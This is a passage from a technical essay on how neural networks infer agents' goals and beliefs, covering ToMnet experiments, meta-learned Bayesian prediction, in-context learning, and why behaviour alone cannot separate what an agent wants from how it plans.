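A first move to the left has a probability of 20% in both species, so it gives no evidence about which species the agent belongs to. The second action does, because a near-deterministic agent is nearly four times as likely to repeat its first move as an agent of the other species. No single Dirichlet distribution gives the same predictions as this mixture. With $\alpha=0.1$, the probability of another left after two lefts is also 84%, but after a left and an up it is 44% instead of the mixture's 25%. Rabinowitz and colleagues found that the jointly trained ToMnet learned a prior over the two species and adjusted its predictions accordingly.

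Something similar happened with their goal-seeking agents, one in five of which paid the high penalty for each move. Suppose an agent walks to the nearest object. A high-penalty agent nearly always does this, and an ordinary agent does it only when its favourite happens to be nearest, about one time in four. The posterior probability of a high penalty is then

$$\frac{0.2}{0.2+0.8\times 0.25}=50\%$$

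If only one agent in twenty had faced the high penalty, the same walk would give 17%. The trained ToMnet made this kind of inference from one walk. After an agent made a long detour to the orange object, the network predicted that the agent would go for orange from anywhere in a new maze. If the agent had instead taken a short walk to the green object, the network mostly predicted that it would go for whatever was near.

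Rabinowitz and colleagues remark that there "should be nothing surprising" in the random-agent result, given what was already known about meta-learning. The result is still a useful check, because few populations of agents have an exact answer to compare with. But the networks learned a prior over habits, since the random agents had not been given goals.

### How close trained networks come

The derivation describes the best possible network, and training may not find it. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) compared trained recurrent networks with the known Bayesian solutions to fourteen tasks. Ten were prediction tasks. One of these was much like predicting the random agents, because the network had to predict the next symbol in a sequence when the symbols' probabilities came from a Dirichlet distribution. The other four were gambling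 problems with two slot machines. After training on episodes of 20 steps, the networks behaved almost exactly like the Bayesian solutions. Training runs that started from different random weights converged on the same behaviour.

Mikulik and colleagues also compared internal states by fitting small networks to translate the trained network's memory into the Bayesian solution's running tallies, and vice versa. The translated states were close to the actual ones and mostly led to the right outputs. But the states of an untrained network could often be matched about as closely, so the agreement in outputs is better evidence than the match between states.

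To match the Bayesian solution, a network needs enough capacity to represent every state that solution distinguishes. For the random agents, up to ten observations of five actions can produce 3,003 different tallies. Modelling agents with more complicated behaviour takes more capacity. When Rabinowitz and colleagues moved on to agents controlled by neural networks, a character embedding of two numbers trained poorly, and they used eight instead. If a network is too small to match the posterior everywhere, training still minimises its average divergence from the posterior over the population, so it will do best on the common sorts of agent.

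Larger networks show slight signs of the same thing. Hülskamp and colleagues trained one on a prior that was realistic but simple enough to check, and compared its predictions with those of a slow sampling method that ran 24 chains of samples for each dataset. The gap was small and concentrated on a few inputs that are rare under the prior. They also trained four copies of a small network on separate samples from one prior. Even with the most training data, the copies disagreed about the most likely label in 7.6% of real-world cases. There is only one posterior for a given prior and dataset, so the copies can't all have found it in those cases.

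A network can therefore infer goals poorly for a rare type of agent, such as one with divided preferences in the ToMnet's population, even if that type has nonzero probability in training. The loss does not constrain the network's output for a history that no agent in the population could produce.

### When the training agents are a fixed list

In the random-agent experiment, the prior could be either the Dirichlet distribution the designer specified or the 1,000 agents drawn from it for training. Strictly speaking, a network would achieve the lowest training loss with a prior that assigns each of those 1,000 agents a probability of one in a thousand.

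The difference can be large when the list is short. Suppose a network trains on two agents, one that goes left 90% of the time and one that goes left 10% of the time, and then observes a third agent that goes left 70 times in 100. With the list as its prior, the network identifies this as the 90% agent and predicts left with probability 90%. With a prior that makes every rate equally likely, it predicts 70%. With 1,000 random agents and at most ten observed actions, the two priors should give nearly the same predictions for most histories, so the ToMnet result can't show which one the network had learned.

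Experiments on *in-context learning* can distinguish them. A trained network learns in context when it adapts to a new task from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed, as the ToMnet does with a new agent. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on tasks in which eight hidden coefficients turn eight inputs into a noisy output. The network had to predict outputs after seeing up to 16 examples. The researchers trained on a fixed list of tasks, with coefficients drawn from a bell-shaped distribution, and varied the length of the list.

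With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer behaved like a Bayesian predictor whose prior was the list of tasks, and it did badly on new tasks. With longer lists it moved away from that predictor. Training on more examples of each task brought it closer to that predictor if the list was shorter than a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, but closer to one whose prior was the whole bell-shaped distribution if the list was longer. This happened even though using the list as the prior would have given a lower training loss. The threshold was lower for a smaller transformer (between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks), and it roughly doubled each time the number of coefficients doubled.

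Raventós and colleagues call the behaviour above the threshold non-Bayesian because it departs from the best predictor for the tasks used in training. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, reply that it is Bayesian under a different prior, the distribution that the tasks came from. One of their experiments is equivalent to the random-agent experiment, with an urn as the agent and balls as its actions. The urn holds balls of several types in proportions drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with $\alpha=1$, and a transformer predicts the next draw.

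The transformers learned the list when there were few urns and the Dirichlet rule when there were many. In between, they learned the general rule first and switched to the list as training went on, and wider networks favoured the list more. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. The list predicts the training data better, but it takes a more complex program to store, and networks find simple solutions first. A formula based on this idea, with three fitted constants, predicted the transformers' outputs very closely. It also implies that the time before the switch grows more than proportionally with the length of the list. Wurgaft and colleagues saw their transformers drift slowly towards the list even when it was very long, whereas Raventós and colleagues saw movement only towards the general rule in such cases.

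Later theoretical work broadly supports this account. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) derives a threshold number of training topics above which the general solution appears first and is later replaced by one specialised to those topics. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the loss on new tasks rises during training with 10 training tasks and falls steadily with 100.

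A designer can avoid the problem by drawing a new agent for every training example, but this is harder when each agent takes a long time to make. For their experiments with learned agents, Rabinowitz and colleagues trained the ToMnet on 120 agents derived from only 30 separately trained networks. They got the rest by permuting the object colours in each network's input, so that an agent that sought blue objects became one that sought pink ones. The ToMnet had evidently learned more than a list of individuals, because it predicted the actions of 120 held-out agents almost as well as those of its training agents, with a loss of 0.73 against 0.72. However, the held-out agents had the same designs and rewards as the training agents and differed only in the random seeds of their training, so the result concerns only new members of the same population.

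### Whether the learned rule has to be Bayesian

Li and Yang accept that the distribution of training tasks "plays the mathematical role of a prior", but write that the learned rule "need not be interpreted as Bayesian". A statistician can judge any procedure by how far its estimates fall from a fixed true value, without assigning probabilities to that value. Under suitable conditions, the posterior mean also approaches the maximum-likelihood estimate as data accumulate. That estimate is the value that makes the data most probable, and it uses no prior.

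The random agents show this when there is enough data. If an agent has gone left 700 times in 1,000, the formula predicts left with probability 70.0% for $\alpha=0.01$ and 69.3% for $\alpha=3$. But the ToMnet never observed more than 10 moves by an agent, and if 7 of those 10 were to the left, the predictions are 70% and 40%. An observer of goals will often have even less data, perhaps a single walk.

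Li and Yang's experiments show the prior's effect in small samples. With 250 observations, their network estimated the coefficients of a logistic regression with a squared error about 32% below that of maximum likelihood. They suggest that the network used prior information from the training tasks to do this. The advantage shrank as the samples grew.

More data also doesn't help if two hypotheses predict the same behaviour. Li and Yang's theorems on estimation exclude this case by assuming that different parameter values produce different distributions of data. Goals and planners don't always meet that condition. Suppose that in every 100 training agents, 20 incur a high penalty for each move and 5 plan only a few steps ahead, and that both groups take the same paths in the available mazes. An ideal network that has ruled out the other 75 will then assign an 80% probability to a high penalty.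 After a thousand more walks, the probability will still be 80%, because each walk is equally probable under both explanations and so leaves the odds where the designer set them. *SelectPFN* (2026) cites a result by Melnychuk and colleagues that the data need not overcome the prior in networks trained on synthetic datasets.

Li and Yang can bound the error at a fixed true value for networks they construct in their proofs. For trained networks, their bounds apply to the average error over new tasks from the training distribution, which can be low even if the errors on uncommon tasks are large.

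A user can judge the network by its error rate without calling it Bayesian, but that rate still depends on the population. Li and Yang recommend a training distribution that reflects what the user knows about the likely parameter values, which is also the usual advice for choosing a prior.

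## Why behaviour alone cannot separate wants from planning

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any behaviour in any environment has rival explanations, because for every reward function, some planner would turn it into that behaviour. Better mazes would distinguish agents that incur a high penalty for each move from those that plan only a few steps ahead, but they would not rule out every rival explanation.

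### Any reward function fits any policy

In their proof, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the agent's whole policy $\pi$, so it could learn nothing more by watching. They treat a planner $p$ as a function that takes a reward function $R$ and returns a policy $p(R)$. The planner covers everything that determines how the agent acts on its reward function, including any false beliefs. A decomposition of $\pi$ is any pair $(p,R)$ for which $p(R)=\pi$.

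Their theorem states that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ with $p(R)=\pi$. To prove it, let $p$ be the planner that returns $\pi$ for every reward function, including $R$.

Suppose an agent always walks to the green object, and someone claims that it loves orange and hates green. The claim fits every walk if the agent's planner heads for green regardless of what the agent wants. Such a planner is implausible, and so is the claim, but the agent's behaviour gives no evidence against that planner.

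The theorem also shows that any planner able to produce $\pi$ does so under some reward function. An observer who first settles on such a planner will therefore always find a reward function that fits, and will get no warning if the planner is wrong.

One remark in the paper matters a good deal for trained networks. To apply Bayes' rule, an observer needs the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed policy given a reward function:

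$$P(\pi\mid R)=\sum_{p}P(\pi\mid R,p)\,P(p)$$

The last factor is the probability of each planner. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the likelihood is undefined without it, so an observer with no distribution over planners cannot use Bayes' rule to infer goals, however much behaviour it has seen. A population of simulated agents supplies this distribution, because anyone who generates the agents must decide how often each planner occurs. A network trained on them can therefore infer goals that behaviour alone does not determine.

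Three decompositions are available for any policy whatever:

- The agent wants nothing (its reward is always 0), and its planner carries out $\pi$ by rote.
- The agent wants to do exactly what it does. Its reward is 1 for the action that $\pi$ takes in each state and 0 for any other, and its planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. This agent never makes a mistake.
- The agent gets $-1$ for each action that $\pi$ takes, and its planner always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. This agent does nothing but make mistakes.

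Armstrong and Mindermann call these decompositions degenerate, and an observer could rule them out by hand. Another construction is harder to dismiss because it starts from a sensible decomposition. For any planner $p$, let $-p$ be the planner that responds to each reward function as $p$ would respond to its negative. Then $(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi$. So any plausible account of what a person wants has a counterpart in which the person wants the exact opposite and makes planning errors that produce the same behaviour.

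### Whether simplicity can choose

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference won't separate wants from planning. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the planner and the reward function.

The first part of the argument is that the degenerate pairs are almost as short as any decomposition can be. Running the planner on the reward function produces $\pi$, so no decomposition can be much shorter than the shortest program for $\pi$. The degenerate pairs need only that program and a few extra lines. This holds in any programming language that can express operations such as "take the largest" briefly.

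The second part is a conjecture, supported by arguments, that the decomposition people would call reasonable is much longer. A reasonable decomposition has to specify how strong each bias is. In one experiment on anchoring, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgments about what is rational also vary between cultures, and even within one person on different occasions. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple recipe without finding one.

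These arguments show that a reasonable decomposition is complicated, but a real person's policy is complicated too, and the arguments don't show that the decomposition is more complicated than it has to be. The shortest program for the policy might work by representing what the person wants and how the person plans. Then the reasonable pair would be as short as any other, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer. The reasonable pair does contain information the policy lacks, such as which habits are biases, but that doesn't prove it takes a longer program to write. The laws of physics and the initial state of the universe contain more information than a list of the events they lead to, yet they may still be the shortest way to write the list.

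This objection does not rule out the sign-flipped twin, because two minus signs add almost nothing to a program's length. A standard simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit, so ten extra bits would make the twin about a thousand times less likely. But the programming language determines which of the two agents has the longer program. If the language has a command for minimising and none for maximising, the sign-flipped agent has the shorter one.

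### One walk to the nearest object

In a small population, the missing distribution is a single number. Suppose a maze contains four objects, and each is equally likely to be an agent's favourite. A share $e$ of the agents take the nearest object, and the rest walk to their favourite, however far away it is. An agent walks to a nearby blue object.

If blue is its favourite, the agent was certain to do this, whichever sort of agent it is. If its favourite is something else, only a nearest-taker would have done it, so the probability is $e$. Bayes' rule gives

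$$P(\text{blue is the favourite}\mid\text{walk})=\frac{\tfrac14}{\tfrac14+\tfrac34 e}=\frac{1}{1+3e}$$

In a maze where blue is far away and pink is near, the agent would go for blue again with probability $(1-e)/(1+3e)$, because only an agent that ignores distance would do so.

| Share of nearest-takers, $e$ | Probability that blue is the favourite | Probability of choosing a distant blue over a nearby pink |
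|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| 0.2 | 0.625 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.29 | 0.06 |

The observer has seen the same walk in every row. In the first row it is sure that the agent likes blue best, but in the last row the probability that blue is the favourite has barely changed from 0.25, its value before the walk.

Even knowing the overall share of agents that take the nearest object isn't enough if taking the nearest object is correlated with liking blue. If the share stays at 20% but none of the nearest-takers has blue as a favourite, then 25% of all agents walk to blue because they like it and 20% because it is near. The probability that an agent walking to blue likes it best then falls to 0.56. If all the nearest-takers like blue best, the probability rises to 1.

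The ToMnet predicted that an agent would return to orange after a long detour to reach it, but would generally choose a nearby object after a short walk to green. It had trained on a population much like the one in the third row. Rabinowitz and colleagues compare its inference with the way children weigh other people's costs and rewards together. Their maps of its predictions show which object the agent is most likely to consume from each starting square.

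The pattern agrees with the table but doesn't test its numbers, because the map shows only which object is most likely, not how likely it is. With $e=0.2$, the two candidates tie in the simplified calculation, so small details of the real population can determine the colour of a square. For example, some ordinary agents like two objects about equally and take the closer one, which favours the nearby object. With $e=0.1$, the calculation gives a probability of 0.69 that the agent would return to a distant green, so the same walk should have produced a mostly green map. The published experiment used only the 20% share, so it shows that the network can weigh the two explanations but not how its answer changes with the population.

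Agents that take the nearest option may do so because they dislike walking or because they fail to look ahead. The table also holds in either case, as long as the agents take the same paths. But only the short-sighted agents would be better off with directions to a distant favourite.

### What a second maze can settle

To compare two explanations, an observer can multiply their prior odds by a likelihood ratio for each walk:

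$$\frac{P(A\mid h_1,\dots,h_n)}{P(B\mid h_1,\dots,h_n)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\prod_{k=1}^{n}\frac{P(h_k\mid A)}{P(h_k\mid B)}$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are complete descriptions of an agent, including its planner, and $h_k$ is its walk in maze $k$.

Suppose the agent from the table walks to blue in a second maze, where blue is far away and pink is close. It can't be an agent that always takes whatever is nearest, so the probability that blue is its favourite becomes 1 for every value of $e$ below 1. Observers who started from the second, third and fourth rows now agree. If agents sometimes made mistakes, each walk would shift the odds by a limited factor, but enough walks would still outweigh almost any prior.

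If the agent takes pink instead, it must be a nearest-taker, and the probability that blue is its favourite goes back to 0.25. It will stay there unless some maze gives the agent a reason to act on its preference. Even the high-penalty agents in the ToMnet's population reveal their preference by taking their favourite when it is only one step farther away than the nearest object.

Other pairs of explanations predict exactly the same behaviour, so every likelihood ratio between them is 1. Suppose one agent gains 1 for reaching the blue object, loses 0.01 for each move, and chooses the path with the highest total. Another loses 1 for reaching the blue object, gains 0.01 for each move, and chooses the path with the lowest total. The first maximises $R$ and the second minimises $-R$, so they take the same path in every maze. If the population has 99 maximisers for each minimiser, the odds stay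 at 99 to 1 however many walks the observer sees. If the designer includes no minimisers, the observer is certain that the agent is a maximiser, but that certainty comes from the designer's choice of population and not from the agent's behaviour.

Leaving out the minimisers is an easy decision, but economics supplies a pair of agents for which the choice is harder. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists who infer preferences from sequences of choices independently arrived at the same exponential formula that computer scientists use for Boltzmann-rational agents. Computer scientists usually read the randomness as error. In the economists' models, people always choose what is best for them, and their behaviour only looks random because it also depends on things the observer can't see, such as a passing preference.

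An agent with $\beta=2$ that chooses between an object worth 1 and an object worth 0 picks the second one 12% of the time. It may have made a mistake each time, or it may have wanted that object at that moment. Any record of such choices has the same probability under both explanations, so a network trained on agents of both kinds would never move from the odds the designer gave them. Whether anyone should correct the 12% depends on which explanation is right.

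In a post called *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong compares general relativity with a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No evidence could change the relative probability of the two theories. This does no harm in physics, because both give the same answer to every practical question. But two accounts of a person's preferences can predict the same behaviour and still imply opposite ways of helping. A comment on the post gives the example of someone who drinks coffee every morning and may either want the coffee or wish they could wake up without it.

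An assistant that doesn't know whether an agent wants $R$ or $-R$ can't avoid the problem by acting cautiously on the agent's behalf. Let $V$ be the value of what the assistant does, measured by $R$, and let $V_{\max}$ and $V_{\min}$ be the highest and lowest values it could have achieved. The assistant falls short by $V_{\max}-V$ if the agent wants $R$, and by $V-V_{\min}$ if the agent wants $-R$. These shortfalls add up to $V_{\max}-V_{\min}$, the largest possible shortfall, so at least one of them is half of that or more. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a more general version of this result by Everitt and colleagues.

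### Beliefs that look like costs

Wants can also be confused with beliefs, even if the agent plans perfectly. Someone who keeps throwing a bean bag short of its target may believe that targets are usually closer than this one looks. Or the person may see the distance correctly but mind overshooting more than undershooting. Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors*, simulated people of this sort and tried to recover both their prior beliefs and their costs. (Their network does the thrower's job instead of the observer's. It learns the best action for any combination of beliefs and costs, and a standard sampling method then works backwards from behaviour.)

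The posterior included the true values, but also a range of trade-offs between nearer expected targets and a stronger dislike of overshooting. When Straub and colleagues fixed either quantity at its true value, they recovered the other more accurately. The same ambiguity appeared in data from real people. One participant had to press on a device with a given force, and the inference about the participant's beliefs about typical forces depended heavily on the type of cost function the researchers assumed.

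Varying how blurry a target looks can help separate beliefs from costs, because people rely more on what they expect when the target is blurrier, while their costs stay the same. Straub and colleagues simulated people whose expectations had a spread of 0.2 on a logarithmic scale, with a visual error of 0.1 in half the trials and 0.2 in the other half. By Bayes' rule, the expectation gets 20% of the weight in the clear trials and 50% in the blurry ones. With 45 trials of each kind, the method separated beliefs from costs quite precisely. It did worse with 90 trials at a single level of blur. The right data can therefore resolve this ambiguity too, but only if the observer can assume that people keep the same beliefs and costs in both conditions and act optimally on them.

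An observer who knows exactly what an agent wants may still be unable to predict what it will do in a new environment. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume an agent that maximises a known utility and correctly predicts the effects of its actions in its training environment. The observer sees all of the agent's decisions and their results there, but not the agent's model of why those results occur.

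In one example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Blood pressure affects the outcome, and two in five patients have it at a certain level. Doctors then want to use the AI for patients on a second drug that holds everyone's blood pressure at that level. The training data don't show how the other three in five would respond at that level. One causal model consistent with all the data implies that treatment 1 would succeed for 80% of patients on the second drug and treatment 0 for 20%, so an AI that has learned this model will choose treatment 1. Another model that also fits the data implies 40% for treatment 1 and 80% for treatment 0, and an AI that has learned it will choose treatment 0.

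Bellot and colleagues derive bounds on how much better the agent could consider one action than another. In the example, the AI may expect treatment 1 to be anywhere from 0.4 worse to 0.8 better than treatment 0, where the largest possible difference is 1. Because this range includes zero, the observer can't rule out either choice. Data from several environments can narrow the range. If part of the environment changes in a completely unknown way, the range widens to the full interval from $-1$ to $1$.

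The same happens if the observer can assume nothing about the agent's utility. A partial assumption narrows the range of possible answers. For example, if there is at least a 90% chance that the outcome is good by the AI's own standard whenever a health marker looks good, the range runs from 0.64 worse to 0.82 better.

A network trained on simulated agents would output a single probability here instead of a range. If its training agents were split evenly between the two causal models, an ideal network would output 50%, and if nine in ten held the first, it would output 90%. The bounds of Bellot and colleagues follow from the data for every population that meets their assumptions, so any more definite answer has to come from the particular agents used in training.

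### How far shared structure helps

However, observers rarely have to interpret one walk in one maze. They see an agent in many situations, or many agents with something in common, and can use each situation to rule out explanations that fit the others. This works well if the observer already knows how the agents plan.

Even then, one environment usually leaves a reward function *partially identifiable*, which means that several reward functions would produce the same behaviour however much of it the observer saw. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly which ones. For a Boltzmann-rational agent with a known $\beta$, two kinds of change to the reward function leave no trace:

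- *Potential shaping* adds rewards that cancel out along every path. For example, an undiscounted agent might gain 0.1 for each step north and lose 0.1 for each step south, then give back any profit or recover any loss on its last step.
- *Redistribution over next states* moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. If a door leads to an orange room half the time and a green room otherwise, rewards of 1 and 0 for entering the two rooms produce the same behaviour as 0 and 1.

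Neither change matters while the agent stays where it is, because the reward functions rank all its possible policies in the same order. A perfect planner reveals less about its preferences than a Boltzmann-rational agent does. If a perfect planner can always reach orange and always does, its behaviour doesn't show whether it prefers green to pink. A Boltzmann-rational agent sometimes ends up at green or pink by mistake, and how often it reaches each one shows which it prefers.

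The ambiguity causes problems when someone uses the inferred reward in a different environment. If the door now always leads to the green room, the two reward functions favour opposite choices about opening it. Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny change in the environment can have this effect. For example, rewards of 1,000 for the orange room and $-1{,}000$ for the green one average to zero when the door is fair, as do the same rewards the other way round. If the door leads to orange 51% of the time, opening it is worth 20 under the first reward function and $-20$ under the second. The ToMnet's population excludes such cases because its object rewards all lie between 0 and 1.

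Observing an agent in more environments removes much of this ambiguity. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Amin and Singh let an observer choose the environments in which it watches an agent. The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, so a much larger maze requires just a few more. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) obtains a similar result from several experts who share a reward function but discount the future differently or act in different environments. Their behaviour determines the reward function up to a constant if their discounting or environments differ enough to satisfy a condition on the rank of a matrix.

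Both results assume that the observer knows how the agents plan, and they can fail if that assumption is wrong. Skalse and Abate study an observer who assumes a Boltzmann-rational agent when the agent is something else. The inferred reward function still gives the correct best policy if, in every state, the agent takes the best action more often than any other. It ranks all policies correctly only if the observer's sole mistake was the value of $\beta$. Occasional slips are therefore fairly harmless, but an agent that regularly prefers a nearby reward to a better distant one will mislead an observer who expects only slips. An observer who assumes a perfect planner can tolerate no error in that assumption.

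Extra mazes can also help when the planner is unknown. For example, one walk in a maze where the only reachable object is five steps away would probably be enough to distinguish the agent that loses 0.5 with each move from the agent that looks only three steps ahead. The first would head straight for the object, because consuming it ends the episode and the penalties. The second would see no reward within three steps, so it would have no reason to go that way.

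This works because the observer considered only two planners, each of which follows one fixed rule in every maze. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies if all the mazes are treated as one large environment. Seeing more mazes eliminates some planners, and some reward functions under each remaining planner. But it can't eliminate the planner that ignores its reward function, which does so in every maze, or the minimiser of $-R$, which always behaves the same as the maximiser of $R$. Shah and colleagues, who tried to learn planners from behaviour in many environments, also needed further assumptions.

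*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) notes that researchers commonly add assumptions until the data single out one reward function, and recommends instead describing what stays ambiguous under each assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann use the term *normative assumptions* for beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They argue that people must share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about what others want and when they are irrational, and could not have learned this from behaviour alone.

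Strong assumptions can still be useful. Rawat and Rust describe a system that inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips by assuming that people choose routes to maximise a reward. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. For recommending routes, it hardly matters whether cyclists avoid a hill because they dislike climbing or because they overestimate its steepness. But a city deciding whether to build a flatter path or put up a sign with the gradient would need to know which reason applies.

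## Where the labels for beliefs and desires come from

To find out whether cyclists dislike a hill or overestimate its steepness, a city would need a network with separate outputs for wants and beliefs. Many goal-inferring networks don't have them. After observing an agent, a network can output:

- *predicted behaviour*, such as an 80% chance that the agent will consume the green object;
- an *unlabelled embedding*, such as the ToMnet's two-number summary of an agent's character;
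- *labelled mental states*, such as a reward of 0.9 for green and a 5% chance that the agent thinks it can reach orange.

An agent's predicted behaviour doesn't determine how to separate its desires from its beliefs, because an agent that prefers green may act just like one that prefers orange but believes a wall blocks the way to orange.

An embedding may distinguish these two agents if they behaved differently in the past, but training on behaviour can't make one of its two numbers mean "desire" and the other "belief". If someone swapped the two numbers in every embedding and adjusted the next layer's weights to undo the swap, every prediction would stay the same, and so would the training loss.

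Naming part of a network "belief" or "desire" doesn't make it learn beliefs or desires. Oguntola, Hughes and Sycara (2021), in *Deep Interpretable Models of Theory of Mind*, describe a model with separate modules for belief, desire and action. If all three are neural networks trained together on the final action, they write, "there is nothing that constrains the intermediate outputs" to match their names. Each labelled output needs its own target values. A simulator can provide these because its program sets each agent's reward function and beliefs before the agent moves. They can't be recovered from recorded paths alone, since more than one combination of wants and planning fits any path. A network trained on the simulator's labels therefore learns whichever split between wants and planning the designer used.

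In *HiVAE*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) built a network with layers called belief, desire and intention, and trained it without labels to predict where simulated pedestrians were going. It predicted better with all three layers than with one or two. But the pedestrians differed only in their preferences, took shortest paths and had no false beliefs, so the belief layer can't have helped by representing who believed what. They acknowledge that the layers "lack explicit grounding to actual mental states".

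### What the ToMnet's embeddings separated

Rabinowitz and colleagues looked for structure in the embeddings of agents controlled by neural networks. The agents earned one reward for reaching a subgoal and another for then consuming their preferred object. They came in three species. Blind agents received only their own last action and reward, sighted agents without memory saw a 5-by-5 window, and sighted agents with memory saw the same window and could remember what they had seen.

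At first the researchers could find little structure in the eight-number character embedding, although the network clearly relied on it. When they gave the network the embedding of a different agent, its loss for predicting which objects the agent would consume rose from 0.14 to 0.78. They then added an *information bottleneck*, which penalises the network for storing information. The character net now produced a bell-shaped distribution $q$ over embeddings instead of a single one, and the loss gained a term

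$$\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$$

where $p$ is a standard bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in each dimension, and $\beta$ rose from 0 to 0.01 during training. For one number with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the divergence is $\tfrac12(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2)$. If the network leaves that number at mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every agent, it pays no penalty and stores nothing. If it uses a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the divergence is 3.1 and the penalty 0.03, which is worth paying only if the number improves the predictions by more than that.

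With the bottleneck, two of the eight numbers represented the agent's species and two others its preferred object. The remaining four stayed at $p$. The embeddings of sighted agents without memory also formed two clusters, one for agents that explored clockwise along the walls and one for agents that went anticlockwise, a difference the researchers hadn't known about.

For blind agents, the numbers for the preferred object also stayed at $p$. Each blind agent had trained with a reward for one object, but it couldn't see where that object was, so its path gave no sign of the preference. Here $p$ is only a convenient default for the embedding. It differs from the population's prior over favourites, in which each of the four objects was the favourite of a quarter of the agents. An embedding left at $p$ gives the prediction net no evidence for predicting anything other than a quarter for each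 object.

The bottleneck separated agents by differences in their behaviour, and Rabinowitz and colleagues could name its dimensions because they coloured each agent's point by its recorded species and favourite object. If the population had also included sighted agents that cared about no object and wandered just as the blind ones did, the two groups would have had the same embeddings, because the character net receives only the agents' paths.

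### Beliefs read from the agents' own networks

In a later experiment, Rabinowitz and colleagues wanted the ToMnet to output an agent's beliefs. The agents were trained networks, so their code didn't list their beliefs. The researchers therefore gave each agent an extra output for where it thought the four objects and the subgoal were. For each of these, the output assigned a probability to each of the 121 squares and to its being absent. During the agent's training, the target for this output was the true location.

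They then trained the ToMnet to predict these statements from the agent's path. The objects sometimes changed places when an agent reached the subgoal. If the agent couldn't see this happen, it kept stating the old locations, and the ToMnet learned to predict this. The ToMnet also learned that agents with a 9-by-9 view noticed changes farther away than agents with a 3-by-3 view did, though its predictions didn't change sharply at the edge of each agent's view.

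However, as Rabinowitz and colleagues point out, the statements "are not *causal* to the agents' policy". The agent computes its statement and its move as separate outputs from the same memory, so deleting the statement output after training would not change how it moves.

In one example, a swap puts an agent's favourite blue object just above it, in full view. The agent's stated locations change at once, but its next move hardly changes, and it turns back for the object only on the following step. Perhaps the agent knew where the object was and its planner was slow to act, or perhaps its belief lagged because the part of the network that controls its moves hadn't yet registered the change. The training labels build in the first explanation, because they define the agent's belief as whatever it states.

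The labels also limit what kinds of false belief can occur. The agents learned to state true locations as accurately as they could, so their mistakes come mostly from not having seen something. They had no reason to state that a favourite object was nearby just because they wanted it to be.

Researchers can test whether information inside an agent affects what it does. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests this in an agent whose network appears to represent which squares it will step on and in which direction. When the researchers added the internal pattern for "never step here" to squares on a short route, the agent's internal plan changed. Rabinowitz and colleagues reported no such test for beliefs. The memory behind an agent's statements may well guide its moves, but another network's correct predictions of those statements aren't evidence that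 the memory does so.

### Beliefs and desires with labels from the simulator

In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind*, Doering and colleagues used a simulator in which beliefs do affect actions, because the program uses an agent's beliefs to pick its destination. The map has 24 destinations, four in each of six categories: classes, food, study, socialising, exercise and home. Each agent has fixed preferences over the categories and over the places in each, and a list of the places it thinks are open. All 24 are open, so any belief that a place is closed is false.

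For each trip the program draws a category, crosses out the places in it that the agent thinks are closed, and draws a destination from the rest. The probability of going to place $g$ in category $d$ is

$$P(g)=P(d)\,\frac{P(g\mid d)\,b_g}{\sum_{v\in d}P(v\mid d)\,b_v}$$

where $b_v$ is 1 if the agent thinks place $v$ is open and 0 if it doesn't. (If the agent thinks all four places are closed, the program draws another category.) The agent then follows one of several near-shortest paths, with shorter ones more likely.

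The training data consist of 2,040 trips by 15 agents. Each agent travels under eight belief configurations. In one it thinks everything is open, and in the other seven it thinks three to five places are closed.

The network receives ten of an agent's past trips, five recent ones, and the current trip so far. A desire output uses the past trips to estimate the agent's preferences over the 24 places. A belief output compares the past trips with the recent ones to estimate the probability that the agent thinks each place is open. The goal output uses these estimates and an embedding of the current trip to predict the destination. Training uses the simulator's values as targets for all three outputs, with extra weight on beliefs. At test time the network gets only the trips.

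Doering and colleagues compared the network's goal predictions with those of an informed Bayesian baseline. The baseline starts from how often the agent has visited each place and applies the Boltzmann formula to each step of the current path. It is informed because it assumes that agents take near-shortest paths, as the simulator's agents do. The table shows how often each method's top guess was right on new trips by the training agents.

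| Share of the path observed | Network | Informed Bayesian baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 31.7% | 30.2% |
| 50% | 36.3% | 34.8% |
| 60% | 40.6% | 38.1% |
| 90% | 58.5% | 67.7% |
| 100% | 55.6% | 93.1% |

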